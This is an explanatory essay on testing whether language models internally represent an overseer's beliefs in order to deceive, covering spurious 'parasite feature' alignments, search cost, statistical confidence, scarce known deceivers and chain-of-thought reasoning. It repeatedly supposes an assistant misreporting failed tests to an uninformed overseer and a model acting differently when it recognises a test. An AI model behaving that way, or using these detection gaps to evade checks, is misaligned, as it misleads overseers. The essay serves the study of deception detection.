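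The paper calls the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Some information in neural networks seems to be encoded non-linearly, so researchers who allow only linear maps may miss a real belief variable. If they allow more complex maps, they have no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. Researchers had the same argument about probes some years earlier and never settled it.

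### A linear map that gets the wrong answer

Linear maps cannot assign an arbitrary code to each pattern, so the proof's construction does not work with them. But *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can still match a network to an algorithm it doesn't use.

A two-number version of the honest assistant shows how this can happen. One number, x, encodes the overseer's opinion as −1 if they know nothing and +1 if they are convinced that the tests passed. No later layer uses x. The other number, y, depends on the test result and controls the report. The assistant reports "passed" when y is negative and "failed" when y is positive. The software has passed its tests, so y is −1 in every run.

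One can describe the same state by x and y − x, a linear change of coordinates that loses no information. Suppose an experimenter decides that x, in these coordinates, is the predicted belief after "failed", and swaps x while keeping y − x fixed. If the overseer in the base run knows nothing, x and y are both −1 and y − x is 0. When x becomes +1, y must also become +1 to keep the difference at 0, and the assistant reports "failed".

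| Overseer in the base run | Overseer in the source run | x after the swap | y after the swap | Assistant's report | Deceptive algorithm's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows nothing | Knows nothing | −1 | −1 | "passed" | "passed" |
| Knows nothing | Convinced | +1 | +1 | "failed" | "failed" |
| Convinced | Knows nothing | −1 | −3 | "passed" | "passed" |
| Convinced | Convinced | +1 | −1 | "passed" | "passed" |

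The assistant scores 100 per cent on a swap meant to detect whether it chooses a report for its effect, even though its report never depends on x. The swap itself created a connection between the overseer's opinion and the report.

Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. It needs a discriminative direction, along which the activations separate two kinds of input, and a steering direction, along which a large enough shift in the activations changes the output. Each direction may have a legitimate function in the network, but the pathway linking them is spurious if the network does not normally use the first to set the second.

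A linear map can read along one direction and write along the other. If h and g are the base and source activations, the swap is

h′ = h + (r · (g − h)) w

where r is the direction it reads, and w determines where and how strongly it writes. Sutter and colleagues prove that a map of this kind passes every swap if the amplification falls within a certain range. It must be large enough to push the output across its threshold when the two inputs belong to different groups. It must also be small enough that the differences between inputs in the same group do not push the output across by accident. Such an amplification exists if

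gap / spread > (max + t) / 2d

where "gap" is the smallest distance between an ordinary activation and the output threshold, "spread" is the largest difference within a group along the discriminative direction, "max" is the furthest that ordinary activations reach along the steering direction, t is the steering threshold, and 2d is the minimum separation between the groups.

The rotations in standard distributed alignment search are safer, because they read and write along the same direction and cannot amplify what they read. In the two-number assistant, a rotation can raise y from −1 only to 0, which is not enough to change the report. But if the assistant stored the overseer's opinion as −2 and +2, a rotation could raise y to +1. Sutter and colleagues prove a second theorem for rotations, with stricter conditions of this kind. An honest assistant might meet those conditions just by storing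 the overseer's opinion as widely separated values.

### Parasites in real language models

Sutter and colleagues looked for parasite features using maps that were only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each map rotated all the activations, then applied a linear change to two coordinates. The swap replaced one of those two coordinates.

The first test used an algorithm that no competent English speaker would use, in which a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject takes a plural one ("the woman next to the counter are"). Pythia-1B does not write like this. Yet after training on 400 pairs of sentences, the maps could reliably use the subject's gender to shift the model between singular and plural verbs in new pairs. Plain rotations had a weaker but noticeable effect. In GPT-2 Medium, rotations did about as well as the more flexible maps. At the best layer, they raised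 the probability of the false algorithm's verb form, relative to the other form, roughly twelvefold. The paper leaves open whether this means rotations find parasite features there too.

The second case is more worrying because nobody would believe the gender algorithm, whereas a benchmark for interpretability methods had proposed this one as plausible. To add 27 and 64, people add 7 and 4, write down 1 and carry 1. If Llama-3.1-8B represents the carry as a separate variable, then replacing its value with the one from 18 + 11, where nothing is carried, should change the answer from 91 to 81.

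Rotations had failed to find the carry, although Llama gets more than 99 per cent of such sums right. The slightly more flexible maps succeeded. A researcher could easily have concluded that Llama represented the carry in a form that rotations missed.

Three further results suggest otherwise. Sutter and colleagues moved prompts to many points in the two-dimensional space the map had found and recorded how the answers changed. The prompts separated into carry and no-carry groups along one diagonal, but the answer changed along the other diagonal. When they did the same for number agreement in Pythia-1B, singular and plural subjects were already in the regions that produced the matching verb forms.

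They then removed the two-dimensional space from Llama's activations. Its accuracy on sums fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while removing random two-dimensional spaces left it at about 99.1. Llama evidently did not need this space to add, although Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

I find the remaining result the most damaging. The researchers trained new maps in which the carry changed the answer by some number other than 10. For every number from 1 to 9, swaps gave the predicted answer at least 96.6 per cent of the time. No sensible method of addition subtracts 3 when there is nothing to carry, so success with 10 is weak evidence that Llama carries.

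These checks can expose particular parasites, but the paper offers no general remedy. Its definition requires the two directions to be "causally independent", a term it leaves informal. It suggests that directions should usually qualify if they concern unrelated features of the data, such as gender and number, or if moving along one does not affect where the other changes the output, though neither condition is necessary. Finding a parasite feature also does not prove that the hypothesised variable is absent, since the model might represent it non-linearly somewhere else.

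### An earlier dispute about subspaces

In 2023, Makelov and colleagues described a similar problem, which they called an interpretability illusion. According to Sutter and colleagues, the illusion combines a direction that separates the inputs but has no effect on the output with a "dormant" direction. The dormant direction does not separate the inputs, but moving the activations along it changes the output. Swapping activations along a line between the two carries information from the first direction to the second.

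Makelov and colleagues thought such a swap unfaithful because it used the network's null space, the directions that later layers don't use. Wu and colleagues replied that a real variable can include these directions. If a network stores a value along both a direction that the next layer uses and one that it doesn't, a search that finds the whole value has found something real, even though part of it has no effect.

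This seems right, but it doesn't solve the problem with the honest assistant in the two-number example. There, x does not normally set y, and that would still be true if another part of the network used x, for instance to decide how politely to address the overseer. Sutter and colleagues therefore treat the earlier illusions as a special case. A parasite feature does not need a dormant direction either. Pythia uses the difference between singular and plural all the time, so a swap may produce activations that look normal, and checking for unusual activations would not necessarily reveal the parasite feature.

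### What the safeguards exclude

Philosophers faced a version of this problem long before neural networks. In their paper on what it is to implement an algorithm, Geiger and colleagues describe early proposals that a physical system performs a computation if some mapping takes its states to the computation's states. A series of "triviality arguments" persuaded many that this condition was too easy to satisfy. David Chalmers responded by requiring the system to have parts whose causal relations match those of the computation. The theorem about unrestricted maps suggests that even a causal requirement is too weak if one can choose the parts freely.

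Geiger and colleagues therefore ask which mappings are admissible, and point out that the answer also affects claims about representation. If a state gets its content from its role in an algorithm, lax rules about mappings will lead us to attribute too many representations as well as too many algorithms. Under a lax enough rule, the honest assistant would count as representing what the overseer will think after each report.

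The simplest safeguard is to limit the map to a rotation of a few dimensions, as Steele and colleagues did. This excludes maps that compute the algorithm's answer themselves, and it makes parasites harder to find. However, a test limited in this way may miss a belief with a more complicated form.

Random subspaces had no effect in their study, so Steele and colleagues could rule out that any disturbance of that size would have changed the answer. But nobody trained the random subspaces to pass the test, so they are a poor guide to what a search can achieve by exploiting unrelated directions. A fairer control is to run the same search for an algorithm that the network cannot plausibly be using, as in the carry experiment. For a deceptive assistant, one could look for a subspace through which the overseer's belief controls whether the report uses British or American spelling. If that search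 succeeds equally well, the original result is little evidence that the network uses the proposed algorithm.

Testing on new items rules out maps that have memorised their training examples, if the items are new enough. In the experiment with Juana and Kristi, the researchers at first held out only the test sentences, so the names in them also appeared in training. When they tested with new names, they could no longer find a map that worked for the untrained 410-million-parameter model. The trained model still had perfect IIA with the complex map and fairly high IIA with a linear one.

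A map can pass an interchange test on new words even if the model does not implement the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues trained a map on Llama in which a review's topic determined its sentiment, with entertainment positive and food negative. They then tested it on nouns and adjectives it had not seen. Switching the topic from one category to the other made the sentiment assigned by the map about 37 times more likely relative to its opposite, on average. The map could use Llama's distinction between food and entertainment, which also applied to the new words.

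A harder test changes how the network gets the information. Steele and colleagues found transfer between stated and inferred beliefs, which rules out a map that depends on one kind of sentence. It would not rule out a parasite that reads a general record of what people believe, if the model has such a record and uses it for something else. Checking for transfer that should not occur, such as their subspace's control over answers about the real colour, is equally important.

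Ablation, or removing the suspected variable from ordinary runs, is the most direct test for parasites. When Steele and colleagues removed a router, the model got the corresponding answers wrong, so it had presumably been using something in that part of its activations. Removing x from the honest assistant, by contrast, would change nothing.

The choice of inputs also matters, because if the software passed its tests and the overseer has no information, a deceptive assistant will probably say "passed" with or without its predicted beliefs. The experimenter should instead use failed tests and vary what the overseer knows. Removing the belief variable should then stop a deceptive assistant from adjusting its reports to what the overseer knows, which an honest assistant doesn't do in the first place. The experimenter also needs to remove random subspaces for comparison, since a model may stop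 adjusting its reports just because it is damaged.

### Predicting what the network will do

Geiger and colleagues argue that these questions about mappings and representation are best explored in connection with generalisation and prediction. For deception, one could test whether the hypothesised algorithm predicts the network's behaviour on new inputs when nobody intervenes. This test has an advantage over IIA because searching for a good map cannot change what the network does in an ordinary run.

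Checking whether the model behaves as the proposed algorithm predicts would rule out several of the false matches. If topic determined sentiment, Llama would call an impressive and rewarding breakfast negative. If gender determined number, Pythia would regularly write "the woman are". If the honest assistant were running the deceptive algorithm, it would tell an uninformed overseer that failed software had passed, which it never does.

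It is harder to tell whether Llama carries, because every correct method of addition gives the same sum for any pair of numbers. Llama's correct answers therefore don't show which method it uses. The two algorithms for A, B and C are an even clearer case, since they are logically equivalent and no ordinary input could distinguish them.

Prediction is therefore a better test of whether an assistant is honest than of why it is dishonest. Suppose the assistant does tell uninformed overseers that failed software passed. New situations can rule out the cue rule, but they can't separate the knowledge rule from the deceptive algorithm, because both still give the same reports. To find out whether the assistant predicts what the overseer will think, the experimenter has to go back to swapping its internal states, using a map chosen before the new tests and left unchanged.

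## Checking the criterion in large models

An experimenter has to find an alignment map before testing it on new inputs. This is harder in a large language model than in a network that adds three digits, because there are many more places to look. The model's size also makes most of the later steps harder.

### Where to look

Suppose a model has 80 layers and reads a prompt of 200 tokens. A belief variable could be at any of 80 × 200 = 16,000 sites, one for each layer at each token. There are 16,000², or 256 million, ways to place the belief variable and one predicted belief. The software-testing assistant's algorithm has four internal variables, counting both predicted beliefs and the goal, so there are about 6.6 × 10¹⁶ ways to place them all. These figures don't include the choice of subspace within each site. Distributed alignment search (DAS) needs a separate training run for each combination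 of site and number of dimensions the experimenter wants to try.

Looking for the four variables one at a time reduces the search to 64,000 sites. Prakash and colleagues narrowed theirs further with a rough first pass, swapping the whole residual stream at a few important tokens, one layer at a time, to see where information travelled. In one version, the base question asked about a character who appeared in the source story but not in the base story. A successful swap changed the answer from "unknown" to a drink.

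This shortcut has limits. A search for one variable at a time would have missed the visibility lookback in the layers where only swapping both halves worked. The stories also followed a template, so the researchers knew which tokens mattered. In an ordinary conversation, nothing marks the tokens where a model might compute what its overseer believes.

Results from complexity theory, which studies how the work a problem requires grows with its size, suggest that even a cleverer method may not always find the right components quickly. In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) studied the related problem of finding a small set of input variables that determines a classifier's output with a given probability. They proved that deciding whether such a set exists is complete for a complexity class called NP^PP. Roughly, one has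 to search an enormous number of candidate sets, and checking even one of them requires counting over an enormous number of possible inputs.

Accepting an approximate answer hardly helps. Listing all d inputs gives a set at most d times larger than necessary, and no fast method can guarantee a much better result unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

That proof concerns a network's inputs, not its internal parts. Adolfi and van Rooij (2023), in a conference talk titled *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, reported a similar result for explaining cognitive systems through their circuits. They found that the task stays hard even if many practical obstacles are assumed not to exist, and that it is also hard to approximate. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied the question for neural networks in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery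 for Inner Interpretability*. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, cite that work for the view that this kind of analysis takes too much computation to be practical on larger models.

Hardness results usually describe the worst case, and trained networks may be easier to analyse. The amount of computation also depends on how strong a guarantee one wants. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) look for circuits, which are subsets of a network's components that reproduce its behaviour on their own. For a network with 16,000 components, around 14 checks would find a circuit that needs at least one of its components. Finding a circuit that needs every one of its components could take on the order of 256 million checks. Even then, the experimenter would know which components produce the behaviour but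 not which algorithm they use.

### Which algorithm to look for

The experimenter also has to specify the algorithm before searching for it. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that this kind of search cannot discover a circuit for an algorithm that nobody specified. Sun and Toneva describe how researchers come up with candidate algorithms as "highly ad hoc". According to *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026), listing every candidate takes a lot of resources, and it is impossible for systems that people do not fully understand, such as a network that predicts how proteins fold.

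This is a bigger problem for negative results than for positive ones. A network meets the criterion if some algorithm of the right form fits it, so one good fit is enough. To show that a network fails the criterion, the experimenter would have to rule out every algorithm of that form. For example, the software-testing assistant might represent how strongly the overseer suspects it of hiding something, rather than the overseer's credence that the tests passed, and choose the report that would arouse the least suspicion. Swaps designed to test for a credence could then fail, even though the assistant is deceptive by the criterion.

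In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) tried to do without a complete hypothesis. They trained GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer language model, to compute "(A and B) or C", where each letter stands for a comparison between items. Their first hypothesis contained only the final answer. DAS found an early location where swapping the answer worked about 78 per cent of the time. They then sorted the inputs into groups within which swaps usually succeeded, and the groups differed in whether "A and B" was true. This suggested that "A and B" was a missing variable, and repeating the procedure on it uncovered A.

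The procedure also showed that the network was not computing "(A or C) and (B or C)", which would have produced the same outputs. But the task had only three basic parts, which the researchers knew. Li and colleagues call the method a structured program search and do not claim that it could interpret a model without a given task and candidate explanation.

*Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* proves that an existing algorithm can find an abstraction without a hypothesis, provided the system has a suitable structure, in which many small parts do similar jobs. The evidence comes from simulations and a network that does arithmetic. Even if the method worked on a language model, someone would still have to show that one of the variables it found represented an overseer's belief.

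Sun and Toneva test whether two models use the same algorithm without having to identify it. They alter components that do not matter to a task and compare the models' internal representations. They tried this on 100 versions each of six hand-written algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The match was close between versions of the same algorithm and weaker between versions of different ones. On a task similar to the one about Juana and Kristi, the method indicated that a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters worked the same way as one with 160 million.

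If this held for deception, researchers could study a small model and apply the findings to a large one. But on the language task, Sun and Toneva relied on earlier studies that had identified which components mattered. The small model also has to be capable of the behaviour, and models with about 3 billion parameters failed Steele and colleagues' false-belief stories.

### How many swaps are enough?

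Prakash and colleagues' swaps succeeded in all 80 cases, which gives 95 per cent confidence that the true success rate is at least 96.3 per cent. If each swap succeeds with probability p, the chance of 80 successes in a row is p⁸⁰, which equals 5 per cent when p is about 0.963. Swaps could therefore still fail three times in a hundred. Showing with the same confidence that they fail less than once in a thousand would take about 3,000 successes without a failure, or about 4,700 swaps if one fails.

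These figures assume the experimenter chose the site in advance. Someone who tries 16,000 sites and reports the best may have found one that scored well by chance. The simplest correction divides the permitted 5 per cent chance of error equally among the sites.

| What the experimenter wants to know | Site chosen in advance | Best of 16,000 sites |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest plausible success rate after 80 successes in 80 swaps | 96.3% | 85.3% |
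| Successes needed to show a failure rate below 1 in 100 | about 300 | about 1,260 |
| Successes needed to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 12,700 |

The calculation also assumes a fixed number of swaps, but people often watch the results come in and stop when they look convincing. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, handles this with confidence sequences. The experimenter calculates a new range after every swap, and there is a 95 per cent probability that all the ranges contain the true value, so the experimenter can stop at any time.

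With the simplest form of this protection, the margin of error after 2,000 swaps is about 7 percentage points either way, compared with about 3 for a test of fixed length. A second form gives a margin that narrows faster when the results vary little. When Asiaee measured how much of GPT-2 Small's behaviour certain components could restore, the second form gave a margin of about half a point.

Asiaee's method also lets an experimenter concentrate on swaps that seem likely to fail. Each of these counts for less in the average, in proportion to how much it was over-sampled, so the result still describes the original population of swaps. This is more useful for finding failures than for confirming success. In one case, the method needed 131 swaps to establish a success rate of 90 per cent, while ordinary sampling needed 64.

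The choice of which population of swaps to test can matter more than the number tested, and tests on different populations can give different but correct results. Asiaee tested a simplified version of a digit-recognition network that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. The simplified and original networks agreed 99 per cent of the time when each of those 256 units had a 10 per cent chance of being swapped, but only 69 per cent of the time when the chance was 50 per cent.

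An accuracy figure for a belief variable likewise applies only to the kinds of prompt and swap the experimenter sampled. If a model deceives in one conversation in a million, 3,000 random conversations will almost certainly not include an example. Asiaee also points out that the method does not establish whether the proposed explanation captures the right causal structure, so a spurious alignment could have a certified accuracy of 99 per cent.

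Hadad and colleagues use software to prove whether a circuit agrees with the full network, within a chosen tolerance, for every input in a small region around each example, rather than testing only a sample of inputs. Circuits found by sampling could stop matching the network after tiny changes to an image. The team has so far applied the method only to image-recognition networks, and a region around one picture is far smaller than the range of conversations in which a model might deceive.

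### Explanations that fit only some inputs

A moderate interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) could mean that an explanation is roughly right for all inputs, or exactly right for some and wrong for the rest. Li and colleagues distinguish these cases by building a graph of the inputs. They connect two inputs if swaps in both directions have the predicted effect, then look for large groups in which at least 98 per cent of the pairs are connected.

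One experiment gave Gemma-2-2B a list of ten people, each filling a container with a drink, and asked who had filled one of the containers. It tested the hypothesis that the model finds the answer by its position in the list. Swaps between prompts succeeded for only 24 per cent of all pairs. The hypothesis worked well for the first three positions and the last, but mostly failed for the six in between. A classifier using the model's internal features could predict which new prompts the hypothesis would work for, and swaps among those prompts succeeded 98 per cent of the time.

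This suggests a gap in the evidence about beliefs. Llama's lookback mechanism also relies on order, and each CausalToM story has only two characters, so every character is either first or last. Gemma is a different and much smaller model, but its results give some reason to test whether Llama could use the lookback mechanism for the sixth person in a long email thread.

A high score within a group can also mean very little. Li and colleagues examined a subspace of Llama-3.1-8B that was supposed to represent the language spoken in a city. Its IIA was 14.3 per cent overall, but about 98 per cent among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones. Swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should change nothing, so a high score there is easy to get. Li and colleagues conclude that the subspace separates a few major languages but does not represent language in general.

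A model might use a deceptive algorithm only when it writes to auditors. If auditors appeared in 2 per cent of the prompts, the algorithm would fit the model badly on average, and an investigator might discard it. Grouping the inputs could reveal where it fits. But almost any explanation will look good on inputs chosen because it fit them, so the investigator would then have to confirm the result on new prompts to auditors, using swaps that should change the report.

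### The shortage of known deceivers

To find out how often a test misses a deceptive model, researchers need models they already know to be deceptive. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't have enough clear examples, and that this is the main obstacle to progress in detecting deception. Existing labels can also be wrong. In one case from MASK, the honesty benchmark, an assistant at a church admits that the staff know about some rodents but invents reassuring details about where the rodents are. MASK labels the answer honest because the assistant told the truth about what the staff know.

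Labels are clearest when a model writes out its plan to deceive. But if researchers count only those cases as deception, they will label as honest every model that deceives without writing out its plan. A detector that has only learned to recognise written plans would then get a perfect score.

Smith and colleagues had hoped to create examples by training, but this did not remove the difficulty. Training a model to misbehave on cue may only give it a reflex, as in the Alice example. Researchers can also train a model on invented documents to try to make it believe what the documents describe. Smith and colleagues say this sometimes fails, especially if the supposed fact is implausible. If researchers also train the model to conceal the belief, they can no longer check for it by asking the model.

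Prompts raise a similar problem, which Smith and colleagues illustrate with Google's Gemini. They gave it instructions saying it was Qwen, another company's model. Gemini then maintained that it was Qwen, and only convincing evidence or contrived prompts changed its answer. When the instructions instead said "Pretend you are Qwen", telling it to stop role-playing was enough. They conclude that the first prompt probably changed what Gemini believed, whereas the second started a role-play. A benchmark that labelled both answers as lies would probably be wrong about the first.

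Smith and colleagues recommend checking existing tests for role-play, studying how far a model's beliefs persist from one context to another, and experimenting with models that take actions, such as coding agents. They also propose having two equally capable models play a game that rewards lying, and giving only one of them a lie detector. If the detector works, that model should win more than half the games. This test doesn't require anyone to label individual lies. The detector must not just recognise which role a player has, since in some games the role predicts who will lie.

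Researchers could make a more specific control for interchange interventions. They could use the method from *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* to train one network to implement the deceptive algorithm and another to implement the honest one. They would then know which algorithm each network had without judging its intent. The control would show whether a search can find a belief variable that training put in a known place. But a model that developed such a variable by itself might store it in a form that the search does not cover.

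### More than one copy of a belief

Hadad and colleagues describe a toy network in which the question "which components produce the output?" has several correct answers. The network takes two bits, x₁ and x₂, and always outputs x₂. One component holds x₂, two hold x₁, and two record whether x₁ and x₂ differ. The first component reproduces the network's behaviour by itself, and so does any of the four pairs that combine a component holding x₁ with one recording whether the bits differ.

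Large models may have similar redundancy. Suppose the software-testing assistant keeps two copies of the overseer's credence and reports "failed" only if both are 0. An experimenter starts with an overseer who knows nothing and replaces one copy with a 0. The report remains "passed", so the experimenter may conclude that this copy has no effect. Replacing both copies would change the report. Starting with an overseer who knows about the failure would also reveal the copy's effect, because changing either copy would then switch the report to "passed". An experimenter should therefore try swaps in both directions, and swap several sites together, before ruling out a variable.

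### Beliefs in written reasoning

A transformer produces one token per forward pass, which is a single run through its layers. Many models now write out a chain of thought, or reasoning in ordinary language, before they answer. They read this text back as input, so a calculation can extend over hundreds or thousands of passes. Smith and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the most sophisticated deception they knew of in language models still relied on written reasoning. They added that deception without written reasoning is harder to recognise, so the known examples may give a misleading picture.

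In such a model, part of the deceptive algorithm may be in the text. The assistant might write "the overseer has not seen the log", then consider how the overseer would take each report before choosing one. A 2,000-token chain of thought in an 80-layer model has 160,000 sites and 25.6 billion pairs of sites.

Swaps also become harder to interpret. Changing an activation early in the reasoning can change the next token and, as a result, every later one. The overseer's belief may enter the reasoning at different points in the base and source runs, or in only one of them, so the experimenter cannot simply swap activations at matching tokens. Since models usually pick tokens partly at random, the experimenter also has to repeat each run many times or fix the random choices.

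When a model writes the overseer's beliefs in its chain of thought, they are easy to edit. An experimenter could replace "the overseer has not seen the log" with "the overseer has seen the log" and let the model continue. If the model then admits the failure, the sentence probably affects what it reports. If nothing changes, the model may have worked out the overseer's belief again from the original prompt. Smith and colleagues warn that a chain of thought does not always reflect the reasoning that produced an answer. Future models may also do more of their reasoning in a single pass, write it in code, or reason without words.

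### Who can run the tests

Most of the experiments on belief mechanisms used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Prakash and colleagues, however, analysed Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3-70B and Llama-3.1-405B. They ran the 405-billion-parameter model with its numbers rounded to 8 bits, which reduces the memory it needs.

All these models have public weights. Developers of closed models generally do not publish parameter counts, so size comparisons are partly guesswork. Users of closed models normally receive text but not activations, so they can vary what a prompt says about an overseer, but only the developer, or someone it gives access to, can swap a belief variable. To judge a developer's claim that it found no deceptive mechanism, outsiders would need to know which algorithms and sites it tested, how it chose the prompts, and whether the same method found mechanisms planted in other models.

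A result for one model may not apply to another. Sun and Toneva cite studies which found that GPT-2 and Pythia models use different circuits for the same sentence-completion task. Within the Pythia family, the larger models used the same basic method as the smaller ones but needed more components.

### What a failed search would support

The reassurance a failed search provides depends mainly on how likely the search was to find a deceptive mechanism if one existed. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has such a mechanism, and uses a test that never raises a false alarm. If the test detects 95 per cent of deceptive mechanisms, a negative result reduces the chance to about 0.6 per cent. If it detects only 30 per cent, the chance falls to about 7 per cent. Without known deceivers to try the test on, the developer can't tell which detection rate is closer to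 the true one.

A failed search alone shows only that none of the algorithms the developer tested fitted the model at the chosen sites, with the chosen kind of map and sample of prompts. The model's behaviour in ordinary runs could support a stronger claim. If the model reported every failure, regardless of what the overseer already knew, it would not be deceiving anyone about the results in those cases, whatever its activations contained. Extending that conclusion to unsupervised use would require some reason to think the model does not behave differently when it recognises a test.
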